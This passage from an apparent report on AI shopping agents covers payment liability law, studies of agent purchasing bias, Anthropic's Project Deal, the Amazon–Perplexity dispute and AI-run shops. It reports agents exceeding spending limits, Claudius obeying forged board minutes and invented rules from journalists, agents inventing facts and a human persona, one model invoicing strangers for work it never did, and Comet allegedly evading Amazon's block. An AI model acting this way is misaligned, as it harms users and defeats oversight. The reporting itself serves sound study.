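Other credentials identify the agent to the shop. Visa has introduced a Trusted Agent Protocol, and Mastercard has introduced a system called Verifiable Intent. Electronic Payments International reports that the two have agreed with the payments company Ant International on a shared "Know-Your-Agent" framework for registering and identifying agents. Each company will still verify agents in its own way, so one network may refuse an agent that another accepts. A shop also can't tell from an agent's identity whether it understood its user.

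Much of this is unfinished. In September 2026, EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, was still collecting comments on a draft for purchases in which "intent needs to be managed over time", according to Digital Transactions' *EMVCo’s Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026). PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that four of the biggest US banks now turn away agents that log in with a customer's details, and that outside agents can view accounts but can't move money on their own.

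### What a payment record settles

Suppose a woman tells her agent to buy garden chairs and spend at most $100. While she is asleep, the agent orders four chairs at $100 each. How much a payment record helps her depends on where the limit was written down.

If she signed a mandate with a total limit of $100, the record shows that the order broke her conditions and that somebody in the chain let it through without checking. She has good evidence against the agent's provider, and perhaps against the merchant or its payment processor.

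Suppose instead that the agent thought the limit applied to each chair. Before she went to bed, it showed her "garden chairs, up to $100 each", and she approved this without noticing the word "each". The signed record then covers what arrived, so it would help the shop and hurt her, even though the agent misread her original request. Asking a buyer to confirm the agent's summary has the same weakness as asking Smith to check his cart.

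In the worst case there is no mandate, because the agent uses standing access to her shop account. Aashis Luitel's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Fortune, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to find a shirt for less than $30 but not buy it, and buys one anyway. The agent's provider has a record of the instruction, the shop has a valid order from the customer's account, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the instruction. The shop accepted an access token that the customer may have approved weeks earlier, and it never received the instruction not to buy, which stayed in the provider's system.

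According to Luitel, a complete record would tie the user's account to a particular agent and task, set limits for that task, link the records of all the companies involved, require a check before every action and reveal any later alteration. The provider would keep the original request alongside the structured limits the user approved, so an investigator could compare "at most $100" with "up to $100 each".

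The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill that Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would partly address this problem. It would generally require agents to keep real-time records if they have authority to act for a user. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority. Luitel objects that the bill doesn't expressly require evidence that connects the different companies' systems.

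GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) argues that existing law can already allocate liability, and that the harder problem is proving who delegated what. GLEIF runs a worldwide system of identifiers for organisations, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Goodwin's lawyers are less hopeful that records will settle disputes, because no instruction covers everything. Their example is an agent that books a flight matching all the user's stated wishes, but with a one-hour connection in which the traveller must clear customs and recheck bags. A perfect record would show that the agent complied, but the traveller could still argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition.

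### Why a mistake may count as authorised

US law protects people well when a thief uses their card. Regulation E, which covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumer accounts, limits what the customer can lose. Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, someone who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss owes at most $50. Someone who reports later can owe up to $500, and can owe more for transfers made after a fraudulent charge has gone unreported for 60 days from the bank statement. A bank that says a transfer was authorised has to prove it.

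These limits apply only to unauthorised transfers. CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, the text and official interpretation from the US consumer finance regulator, excludes from that category transfers by a person to whom the customer gave the card or other means of access. Under the interpretation, a customer who lets a relative or co-worker make transfers is "fully liable" if that person goes beyond the permission, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The rule is based on the assumption that customers can choose and supervise the person they give a card to.

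Lawyers disagree about how well this applies to software. Goodwin considers the question largely settled between customer and bank, and holds that a user who gives an AI her credentials is responsible for what follows, as she would be with a human. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the trade group for US retail banks, treats as unsettled whether giving an agent access triggers the exception at all. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. An AI model is neither, but the company that runs it is an organisation, so a bank can argue that the customer gave her card to the company. That argument is weaker for an agent such as OpenClaw, which runs on the customer's own machine. In that case, the bank might argue that the customer made the payment herself, using a tool.

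The rules also don't clearly cover hijacked agents, according to the Consumer Bankers Association. A transfer counts as unauthorised if a criminal obtained the card from the customer by fraud, but an attacker who uses prompt injection to make a customer's agent buy something never obtains the card from them.

Regulation E also lets customers report errors other than unauthorised transfers, including an "incorrect" transfer. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw warns banks in *New Reg E Liability* (2026) that such rules may leave them paying for agents' mistakes. The buyer of the chairs could argue that $400 was incorrect because she had said $100. Her bank would probably answer that it transferred the amount the agent requested.

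For credit cards, Regulation Z limits the customer's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014) treats a charge as authorised if the person who made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct gives others reason to believe that someone may use the card. The agent had no actual authority to spend $400. But a shop that received a valid credential and never saw the $100 limit had no reason to doubt the agent's authority, so the charge probably counts as authorised here too.

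Credit cards have an advantage at the next step, because a cardholder can dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. If the dispute succeeds, the issuer credits her account and the merchant usually bears the loss. The right to dispute doesn't clearly cover chairs that arrived as the agent ordered them. Goodwin warns merchants about customers who just dislike what an agent chose but report it as a delivery problem.

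### The $400 order under each rule

The order for the chairs shows how much the payment method matters. The table assumes the buyer doesn't want the chairs. If she keeps them, she has benefited from the payment, and neither regulation treats it as unauthorised.

| How she paid | If a thief had spent the $400 | If her own agent spent it |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | She owes at most $50 by law, and nothing under the networks' own rules | Probably authorised, but she can refuse the chairs and dispute the charge; the shop loses if she succeeds |
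| Debit card | She owes at most $50 if she reports promptly and possibly all $400 if she doesn't; nothing under the networks' own rules | She probably bears the loss, unless the networks' additional dispute rights help her |
| Electronic bank transfer | The same legal limits as for a debit card, without the card networks' promise | She probably bears the loss and has to ask the shop for a refund |
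| Wire transfer | She bears the loss if her bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith | The same |

Reporting the theft late doesn't always make her liable for the full $400. If the thief spent the money within two business days after she discovered the card was gone, she owes only $50. She owes the full $400 if the thief spent it after those two days and the bank shows that a prompt report would have prevented it. When her agent makes the purchase, reporting it promptly only protects her against further purchases.

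According to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, American Express is the only card provider that currently offers protection against an agent's incorrect purchases. New payment systems based on cryptocurrency may have lower fees but lack the card networks' protections. The Consumer Bankers Association points out that an agent looking for the lowest price might choose one of these systems without its user understanding the difference.

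The buyer could also pursue the company behind the agent. No payment statute settles that dispute, so the outcome would depend on general contract and agency law, what she said, how the agent interpreted her instructions, and which records survive. Few people would do this over $400. Participants at the symposium behind the Consumer Bankers Association's paper doubted that customers could bring many small claims, given the legal costs and the arbitration clauses that keep customers of most online services from suing as a group.

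The simplest way for a user to limit her losses, whoever is legally liable, is to limit the money the agent can spend. Kiplinger reports a security executive's advice to give the agent a separate bank account with a small balance. If the account holds $100 and has no overdraft, an order for $400 fails. A debit card gives her weaker rights than a credit card, but she has only $100 at stake. She would have to add money before any larger purchase, which is a form of approval, but one needed much less often than checking every cart.

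### The United Kingdom and the European Union

British and European rules also depend on consent. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. Banks must refund unauthorised payments, but customers may have to bear the first £35 if someone used a lost or stolen card, and may bear the whole loss if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The EU's 2015 payment services directive is similar, with a limit of €50. When an agent exceeds its instructions, the question in both places, as in the United States, is whether consent to the agent is consent to whatever it buys.

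Two other rights could help the buyer of the chairs. Under one, a customer who authorises a card payment without specifying the exact amount can ask her bank for a refund within eight weeks if the shop takes more than she could reasonably have expected. Giving an agent a maximum but no price resembles that kind of authorisation. But the buyer's bank could reply that the agent, acting for her, agreed to exactly $400 at checkout.

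The second right is more useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's fault. British and EU consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The buyer could return the chairs, perhaps at her own expense, whether or not the agent had authority to order them. American online shoppers have no general federal right to do this. Even in Europe, the right excludes food that spoils quickly, so it wouldn't have helped Smith with his eggs.

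The UK's Financial Conduct Authority plans to apply its existing rules to AI agents, CeFPro Connect reports. These include the consumer duty, which requires financial firms to work toward good outcomes for their customers, and a regime that holds senior managers personally accountable. These rules bind regulated firms, and a developer of shopping agents may not be one. The EU has agreed on new payment rules that require banks to reimburse victims of criminals posing as their bank, according to ThreatMark's *Liability Moves Upstream*. Such fraud is a different problem from an agent misunderstanding its own user.

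### The banks' principles and the case for charging developers

In September 2026 six large banks, including Bank of America, Capital One and ING, published principles for purchases by agents. The banks warned that agent shopping could outpace consumer protections, expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). Payment companies were already moving ahead with the technology, according to *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (Pizzolato, 2026).

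KSL reports that banks are telling customers to watch what permissions they give agents. If a customer authorised an agent to buy things and it misunderstood her, she may have to pay the charge. That is a fair reading of the US rules, but it also benefits the banks, which would otherwise face many of these claims. In December 2026, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* reported that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies for agents are unfair.

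Consumers have a strong case for making the companies that build and sell agents cover these losses. The developer decides how an agent interprets "at most $100", whether it checks the total before paying and when it stops to ask. The user can't see or fix any of this. A developer can also spread the cost of occasional mistakes over millions of customers, while a single wrong order may take a week's grocery money from one household. If users bear losses that are each too small to sue over, the developer saves little by preventing them.

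The history of electronic payments supports this. The law behind Regulation E, which Congress passed in 1978, limited customers' losses from a technology they didn't yet trust. The Consumer Bankers Association itself credits those limits with giving people the confidence to move from cash and cheques to cards. It expects no new legislation soon, and suggests private rules that would bind developers, merchants and banks, as the card networks' rules do now. Such rules might work, but the companies that write them would also have to pay under them.

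The opposing argument is that users cause some of these losses too. They give vague instructions, change their minds and occasionally lie. If developers had to refund every purchase a customer regretted, honest users would pay for dishonest ones through higher prices, and agents would ask for confirmation so often that they saved little time. This is a good reason to limit developers' liability, but a weak reason to make users pay for every mistake. A $400 order under a recorded limit of $100 is a clear error, and the developer is best placed to prevent it. An unattractive chair within the budget is a risk the user took by letting the agent choose. In ambiguous cases, a developer that kept the original instruction could show whether its agent's interpretation was reasonable, and one that didn't has a weaker claim to the benefit of the doubt.

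Insurance could cover part of the gap. Lichtenberg's *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (2026) describes an agent that loses $10,000 on a trade its user never wanted. On who must repay the money, Lichtenberg writes, "Right now, nobody has to." He reports on a proposed Agentic Risk Standard, by researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two smaller organisations, which would adapt escrow and insurance to agents. With escrow, a third party would hold the $400 until the buyer had accepted the chairs. That protects her but makes the shop wait for its money, so it suits a large or unusual purchase better than a weekly grocery order.

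### What people say they would allow

A Visa survey found that 23% of US consumers trust generative AI to handle payments for them, KSL reports. Visa sells payment systems for agents, so it has an interest in showing that people want the kind of safeguards it offers. The low figure is consistent with other surveys, though most of those also came from companies that sell to banks and shops.

Few people would let an agent buy things without asking. In a survey of more than 25,000 consumers in 16 countries by the consulting firm Accenture, 9% would let an agent buy things without their approval, according to TechRadar's *Are we finally starting to trust agents?*. Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent* gives a figure of one in ten. Three-quarters of the online adults surveyed in the United States, Britain and Canada were uncomfortable with an agent that buys and pays by itself, according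 to Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*. The consulting firm Deloitte found that 83% of bank customers would feel anxious about an agent acting on their finances without approval.

Other questions produce higher figures. In the Accenture survey, 32% would let an agent make the final purchasing decision within limits such as a budget, before payment. In the same survey, 74% would trust a personal agent more than their best friend to buy something for them. Since so few would let an agent buy unsupervised, the 74% may mostly reflect low trust in friends to shop for them.

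PYMNTS's *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping*, based on a survey of 2,299 US adults, reports that 49% of those already interested in such agents would let one make both routine and larger purchases. Interest rose sharply when people could preview an action, approve it or undo it. Respondents also trusted banks, digital wallets and card networks more than AI companies to provide a shopping agent. Those businesses have an established practice of refunding fraudulent charges but, for the most part, not of refunding an agent's mistakes.

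In the Accenture survey, 31% said that a successful low-risk purchase, such as groceries, could make them more willing to trust agents. Several correct grocery orders are decent evidence that an agent will get the next one right, but weaker evidence that it will choose the right flight or furniture, where it has to interpret vaguer wishes and a mistake costs more. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju found that people tend to carry their opinion of an AI from one task to the next, so a shopper may raise the agent's spending limit because it ordered groceries correctly, even though those orders didn't test how it handles more expensive purchases.

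## Agents that choose and bargain for someone, and whose side they are on

The buyer of the garden chairs could see that her agent had overspent. If it had kept to $100 and picked a poor chair, she might never have known, because she didn't see the chairs it passed over. Wheeler and colleagues point out that a provider can optimise a competent agent for the provider's commercial goals instead of the user's. To judge whose interests her agent served, the buyer would have to know what else was on offer and why the agent didn't choose it.

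### What sways an agent's choice

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to see what agents buy when the user leaves the choice to them. For each of eight kinds of product, such as staplers, toothpaste and washing machines, the shop showed eight Amazon listings in two rows of four. The agent, told only to choose something that "would work well for a typical person", looked at the page, explained its reasoning and put one item in the cart.

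The newest models almost never failed when the researchers specified a budget, a colour or a brand. The agents did worse when they had to notice an advantage unprompted. When the listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 missed the cheaper one about 9% of the time. When one listing instead had a rating 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4.1 missed it about 15% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 about 29%.

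For the main experiment, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each kind of product. They shuffled the positions, slightly changed the prices, ratings and review counts, and attached labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. A label's effect on sales therefore couldn't come from better products having better labels.

They analysed the purchases with a conditional logit, a standard model of choice that gives each product a score *U* by adding up the effects of its price, rating, reviews, position and labels. The chance that the agent picks product *j* is exp(*U*ⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(*U*) over all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label added 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds of a purchase by exp(1.06), or about 2.9. If the agent would otherwise choose a product 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9), the label raises that chance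 to 24.3%.

The table shows how several changes affect a product that starts at 10%. The last row follows from the fitted model.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |

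So a label awarded by the shop was worth far more to a seller than a 10% discount. A product's position on the page also affected the agents' choices. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to choose products in the right half of the page. Position still mattered when the agents received a plain text list of products instead of a web page.

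Sellers could also gain by changing their wording. The researchers gave a second AI model a product's features and its competitors' sales, and asked it to rewrite the product's description without inventing anything. Average market share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but a quarter produced large gains. One mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1.

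These choices were not disloyal, since nobody was paying the agents' makers to favour particular products, and the agents chose sponsored products slightly less often than identical unsponsored ones. But an agent that responds so strongly to position and labels gives a good deal of influence to whoever arranges the page, usually the shop. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, but also telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, so a user who states clear preferences gets some protection.

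The percentages are out of date because newer models have replaced all three. Even a small update could change the results. When Google moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from a preview to its official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. The study didn't include human shoppers, who also tend to choose what appears first, so it can't show whether people would have bought better things themselves.

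### Bargaining through agents

In that shop, only the buyer had an agent during the purchase, and prices were fixed. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Microsoft, simulates a market in which both sides use agents. Agents for invented customers search for businesses, question them, negotiate and pay, while other agents answer for the businesses. Researchers can use this to measure how much customers and businesses gain from the whole market, and to test whether one agent can manipulate another. Because the customers are invented, the simulation can't show whether real people would like what their agents bought.

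In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real belongings for 69 Anthropic employees. In December 2025, each employee received $100 and an agent. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

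The company also ran three other versions of the market, but nobody carried out the deals from those. In two of the four versions, including the real one, Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. The employees didn't know about this difference.

People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For items that sold at least twice across the four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so having Haiku, the weaker agent, cost a user roughly an eighth of the price. One broken folding bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

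The employees mostly didn't notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in three. These people could compare their results across four markets, whereas someone using a single agent at home would have only one result to judge.

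Anthropic sells both models and benefits commercially from the finding that the more expensive one bargains better. The participants were Anthropic employees who had volunteered to trade with colleagues, in a market that wasn't especially competitive. But the models were assigned at random, which makes the price difference hard to dismiss. Wheeler and colleagues also cite separate negotiation experiments in which consumers with weaker models lost money. As with the shopping tests, the models date from 2025. A newer small model may bargain better than Opus 4.5 did, but its user could still lose to someone with a newer large one.

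### What households gain, and which households

The clearest benefit is saving time. After an interview of less than ten minutes, an employee's agent could look through more than 500 listings and negotiate over several at once. Of the participants, 46% said they would pay for such a service. But the agents knew little about their users, and one bought a man a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

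Shopping pages will probably change as well, because sellers have a reason to write for agents if wording can sway them. Human readers may then find the descriptions less useful. In Allouah and colleagues' experiment, the sellers' model was told not to invent features. Real sellers may be less careful, and an agent can't physically check whether a chair is solid oak. Agents may also concentrate sales. In the tests, they never chose some brands of stapler. If millions of households used the same model, one update could ruin a small manufacturer even though its product was as good as before.

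Agents could narrow the gaps between what households pay for the same service, because many people never bargain or switch suppliers. Suppose an internet provider charges $80 a month but offers $60 to anyone who calls and threatens to leave. A customer who hates making such calls, or has no time for them, pays $20 a month more than a neighbour who makes them. Even a mediocre agent that got the price down to $68 would close more than half of that gap.

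In Project Deal, employees who told their agents to bargain aggressively didn't pay less or sell more often. Their items sold for about $6 more, but mainly because they had asked for higher prices to begin with. So a shy person with a good agent may do about as well as a pushy person, which isn't true when people bargain for themselves.

But the same experiment suggests that the quality of the agent could replace personality as a source of inequality. Companies can afford the strongest models and have thousands of negotiations to learn from. The internet provider could use such an agent to work out which customers would really leave, and raise its standard price to $90 to pay for their discounts. Customers without an agent would then be worse off than before. Those with a weak agent might get $75 and be pleased, not knowing that others were paying $60. People usually switch products when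 they notice bad results, but the participants in Project Deal didn't notice them.

Both effects can happen at once. People who never haggled have the most to gain from even a basic agent, if companies don't raise their standard prices in response. The gap between strong and weak agents matters more for large purchases, where an eighth of the price could be thousands of dollars. The gap would matter less if good agents were cheap, which depends on competition between their makers and on whether shops accept all of them.

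### Amazon, Perplexity and the right to bring an agent

In 2025, the AI startup Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on sites such as Amazon. Comet runs on the user's computer, but the Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about what to do next.

Amazon had told Perplexity before the release that it would not allow this. Amazon alleges in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it (as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). Amazon (2025) then sent a letter demanding that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and identify its agents. Amazon sued that November, and in March 2026 a federal judge in California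 ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out while the case continued. An appeals court soon put the order on hold.

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law that prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in an earlier case, Facebook was able to shut out another company's service even though users had given it their passwords. Amazon argued that Perplexity was likewise entering its computers, because Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant. Perplexity replied that only the user's own browser communicated with Amazon, much as Apple's Safari does when it fills in an address at checkout.

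The appeals court sided with Perplexity in August 2026 and cancelled the judge's order. The Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) treats the Assistant as a tool and the user as the one accessing Amazon. The judges noted that the Facebook decision had assumed access without discussing it, and they worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping an agent shop. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

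Perplexity's victory was narrow because the judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to prove "access" on the facts before them. They did not consider whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions on other grounds, and they noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service.

Amazon soon made two moves that rely on contract law instead of hacking law. On 20 September it began blocking Meta's Muse, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. The next day it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI.

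The change of strategy matters to households because customers accepted Amazon's terms. People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". A customer who sends an agent could therefore be breaking her own contract, even if the agent's maker has broken no law. And if, as the court reasoned, she is the one who enters the shop, a shop or bank has another argument that she also placed a mistaken order.

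Amazon and the makers of shopping agents both present themselves as protecting shoppers. Amazon objects that Meta's Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and bypasses personalised recommendations. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon has also complained that Perplexity's Comet doesn't offer to add products to an existing delivery, according to Thurrott's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over Comet's Agentic Shopping Capabilities*. Perplexity answers that Amazon wants to keep showing people advertisements. The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity's Comet agent* points out that Amazon earns money from sponsored placements, which shopping agents could threaten. Amazon also sells its own agents.

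Amazon has a reasonable case for knowing when software is shopping in its store, because a shop that can't recognise an agent will find it harder to investigate fraud or a mistaken order. But a shop can easily block an agent that identifies itself, and the identification Amazon wanted in the Comet dispute would have let it block the Assistant. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves would help shoppers only if it also limited the reasons a large shop could give for turning them away. Otherwise the shop's own agent, which works for the seller, might be the only one left.

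### Keeping an agent loyal

One proposal is to favour agents that users control over agents that belong to a shop or platform. A user who can choose the model, read the instructions and switch providers has some power over a disloyal agent. Control is a matter of degree, though. Comet runs on the user's computer, but its Assistant depends on Perplexity's servers, so it is independent of Amazon but not fully under the user's control. An open-source agent such as OpenClaw gives the user more control and more responsibility for security, but the user still has little way of knowing whether its model has learned to favour certain brands.

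A legal duty of loyalty would apply no matter who ran the agent. People who buy or negotiate for a client ordinarily have to put the client's interests first and may not take secret commissions. Contract and payment law already apply to deals that AI models make for people, so Anthropic goes too far when it writes that legal frameworks for such transactions "simply don't exist yet". But it is unclear whether an agent's maker owes its users loyalty. The duty would have to fall on the company that supplies the agent, and lawmakers would have to prevent companies from cancelling it in their terms of service.

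The main objection to a duty of loyalty is that disloyalty is hard to prove. Two garden chairs at $95 may be equally good, and a company can defend almost any single choice. The duty would work best against practices that leave a record, such as a contract that pays the maker for steering customers or an instruction to rank its partners first. It would do less about an unintended bias that arose in training.

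A milder rule, and one easier to enforce, would require an agent's maker to tell users which sellers pay it commissions and how much. A notice at checkout would have limited value because the user isn't there to see it, so it would need to appear when she sets up the agent and again in its report of each purchase. Even then, she would know only that the maker had a motive to favor those sellers, not whether the commission had changed what the agent bought.

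Independent testing could show whose side an agent is on. Allouah and colleagues propose public profiles of how each agent responds to price, position, ratings and labels, so that users and regulators can compare agents. The same method could test loyalty. A tester would run an identical shopping task many times and change only which seller pays the agent's maker. If the agent's purchases shift toward whichever seller is paying, the agent is serving its maker. The tester would need disclosure of who pays whom and would have to repeat the test after every significant update. Individual users can't do this because each sees only a few of an agent's choices and rarely sees the alternatives.

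## An agent that runs a shop

A shopping agent's job ends when the chairs arrive, but an agent that runs a shop has to keep deciding what to order, what to charge and how to answer customers, and its earlier decisions affect the later ones. If it prices a product below cost, it loses money on every sale until somebody notices. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI models by letting them run businesses, have been trying out such agents since early 2025.

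### From an office fridge to a shop with staff

In the spring of 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers on Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit and not let its balance fall below zero. Andon Labs' employees filled the shelves and acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent. Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. It lost money fastest when it bought a load of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid.

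A second phase followed later that year with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. According to the follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius got better tools, shops in New York and London, and two AI colleagues: a chief executive named Seymour Cash and a merchandise designer named Clothius. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. Claudius still couldn't pay for anything itself, so a person checked every purchase.

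In mid-November 2025, the Wall Street Journal let Claudius run a vending machine in its newsroom. According to Joanna Stern's account in To Vima, the older version, which used Sonnet 3.7, followed its rules while only a few colleagues could write to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. One spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Another cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, so it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

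After a week, the newsroom got the newer version, with Seymour Cash in charge. For a while Claudius refused price cuts. Then the first journalist produced a PDF about the company's legal purpose and forged board minutes suspending Seymour's powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed the documents to Seymour, who accepted them after some discussion, and everything was free again.

In 2026, Andon Labs gave its agents far more to decide. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco and gave $100,000, a company card and the goal of making a profit to Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely,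 according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By September the $100,000 was down to $60,000, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The full loss may be larger, because two full-time wages in San Francisco would alone use up most of $40,000 in five months.

The lab also opened a café in Stockholm that April, run by Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, with a budget of about $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Within weeks, Mona had spent more than $16,000 and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. Landymore blames needless supplies for the spending, but The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that much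 of the money went on one-time setup costs. The later figures are harder to explain by setup costs. In November, Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the café's revenue.

Agents have also run online businesses with no staff and little supervision. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes giving each of seven models $300 and a computer and telling it to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, then sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had never done. The lab voided the invoices.

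Andon Labs ran a stricter version that started on 30 November, with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. Each model started five businesses with $1,000 apiece under rules that banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all fifteen had lost money after 77 hours. Andon Labs' results page, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, lists a funeral-programme printer that made two sales and lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. An agent that spent nothing would have ranked higher, and few new businesses are profitable within three days, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is the best manager.

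### Invented facts and forgotten ones

The first Claudius told customers to send money to a payment account that didn't exist. It also described a conversation with a made-up Andon Labs employee, then claimed for a day to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer. The newsroom version told a journalist that it had left cash for her beside the machine.

Better models still make false claims. Luna told an NBC reporter by phone why it had chosen a brand of tea, although the shop sells no tea. Minutes later it emailed to correct itself, Moneywise reports. It also claimed to have signed the lease, which a person had to do. Part of the cause is that Andon Labs chose a faster, cheaper model for Luna's speech, including its conversations with customers at the counter. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* explains that this model, Gemini Flash-Lite, gets confused more easily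 than the one that handles Luna's written work.

Forgetting is a separate problem that gets worse the longer a business runs. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A shop's history soon outgrows that limit, so the agent has to rely on notes and search them at the right moment. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a café with a handful of employees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that Mona forgot an order once it dropped out of the context window. On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

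Memory doesn't explain all of Mona's purchases. According to the lab's own post, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where the staff expected them to explode. An employee who had been in the kitchen even once would have known not to buy them.

Agents can also drift while they still have the relevant facts. A customer pointed out to the first Claudius that its 25% discount for Anthropic employees applied to nearly all its customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. In the second phase, Claudius and Seymour Cash sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". More forceful instructions mostly stopped these exchanges.

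### Prices and persuasion

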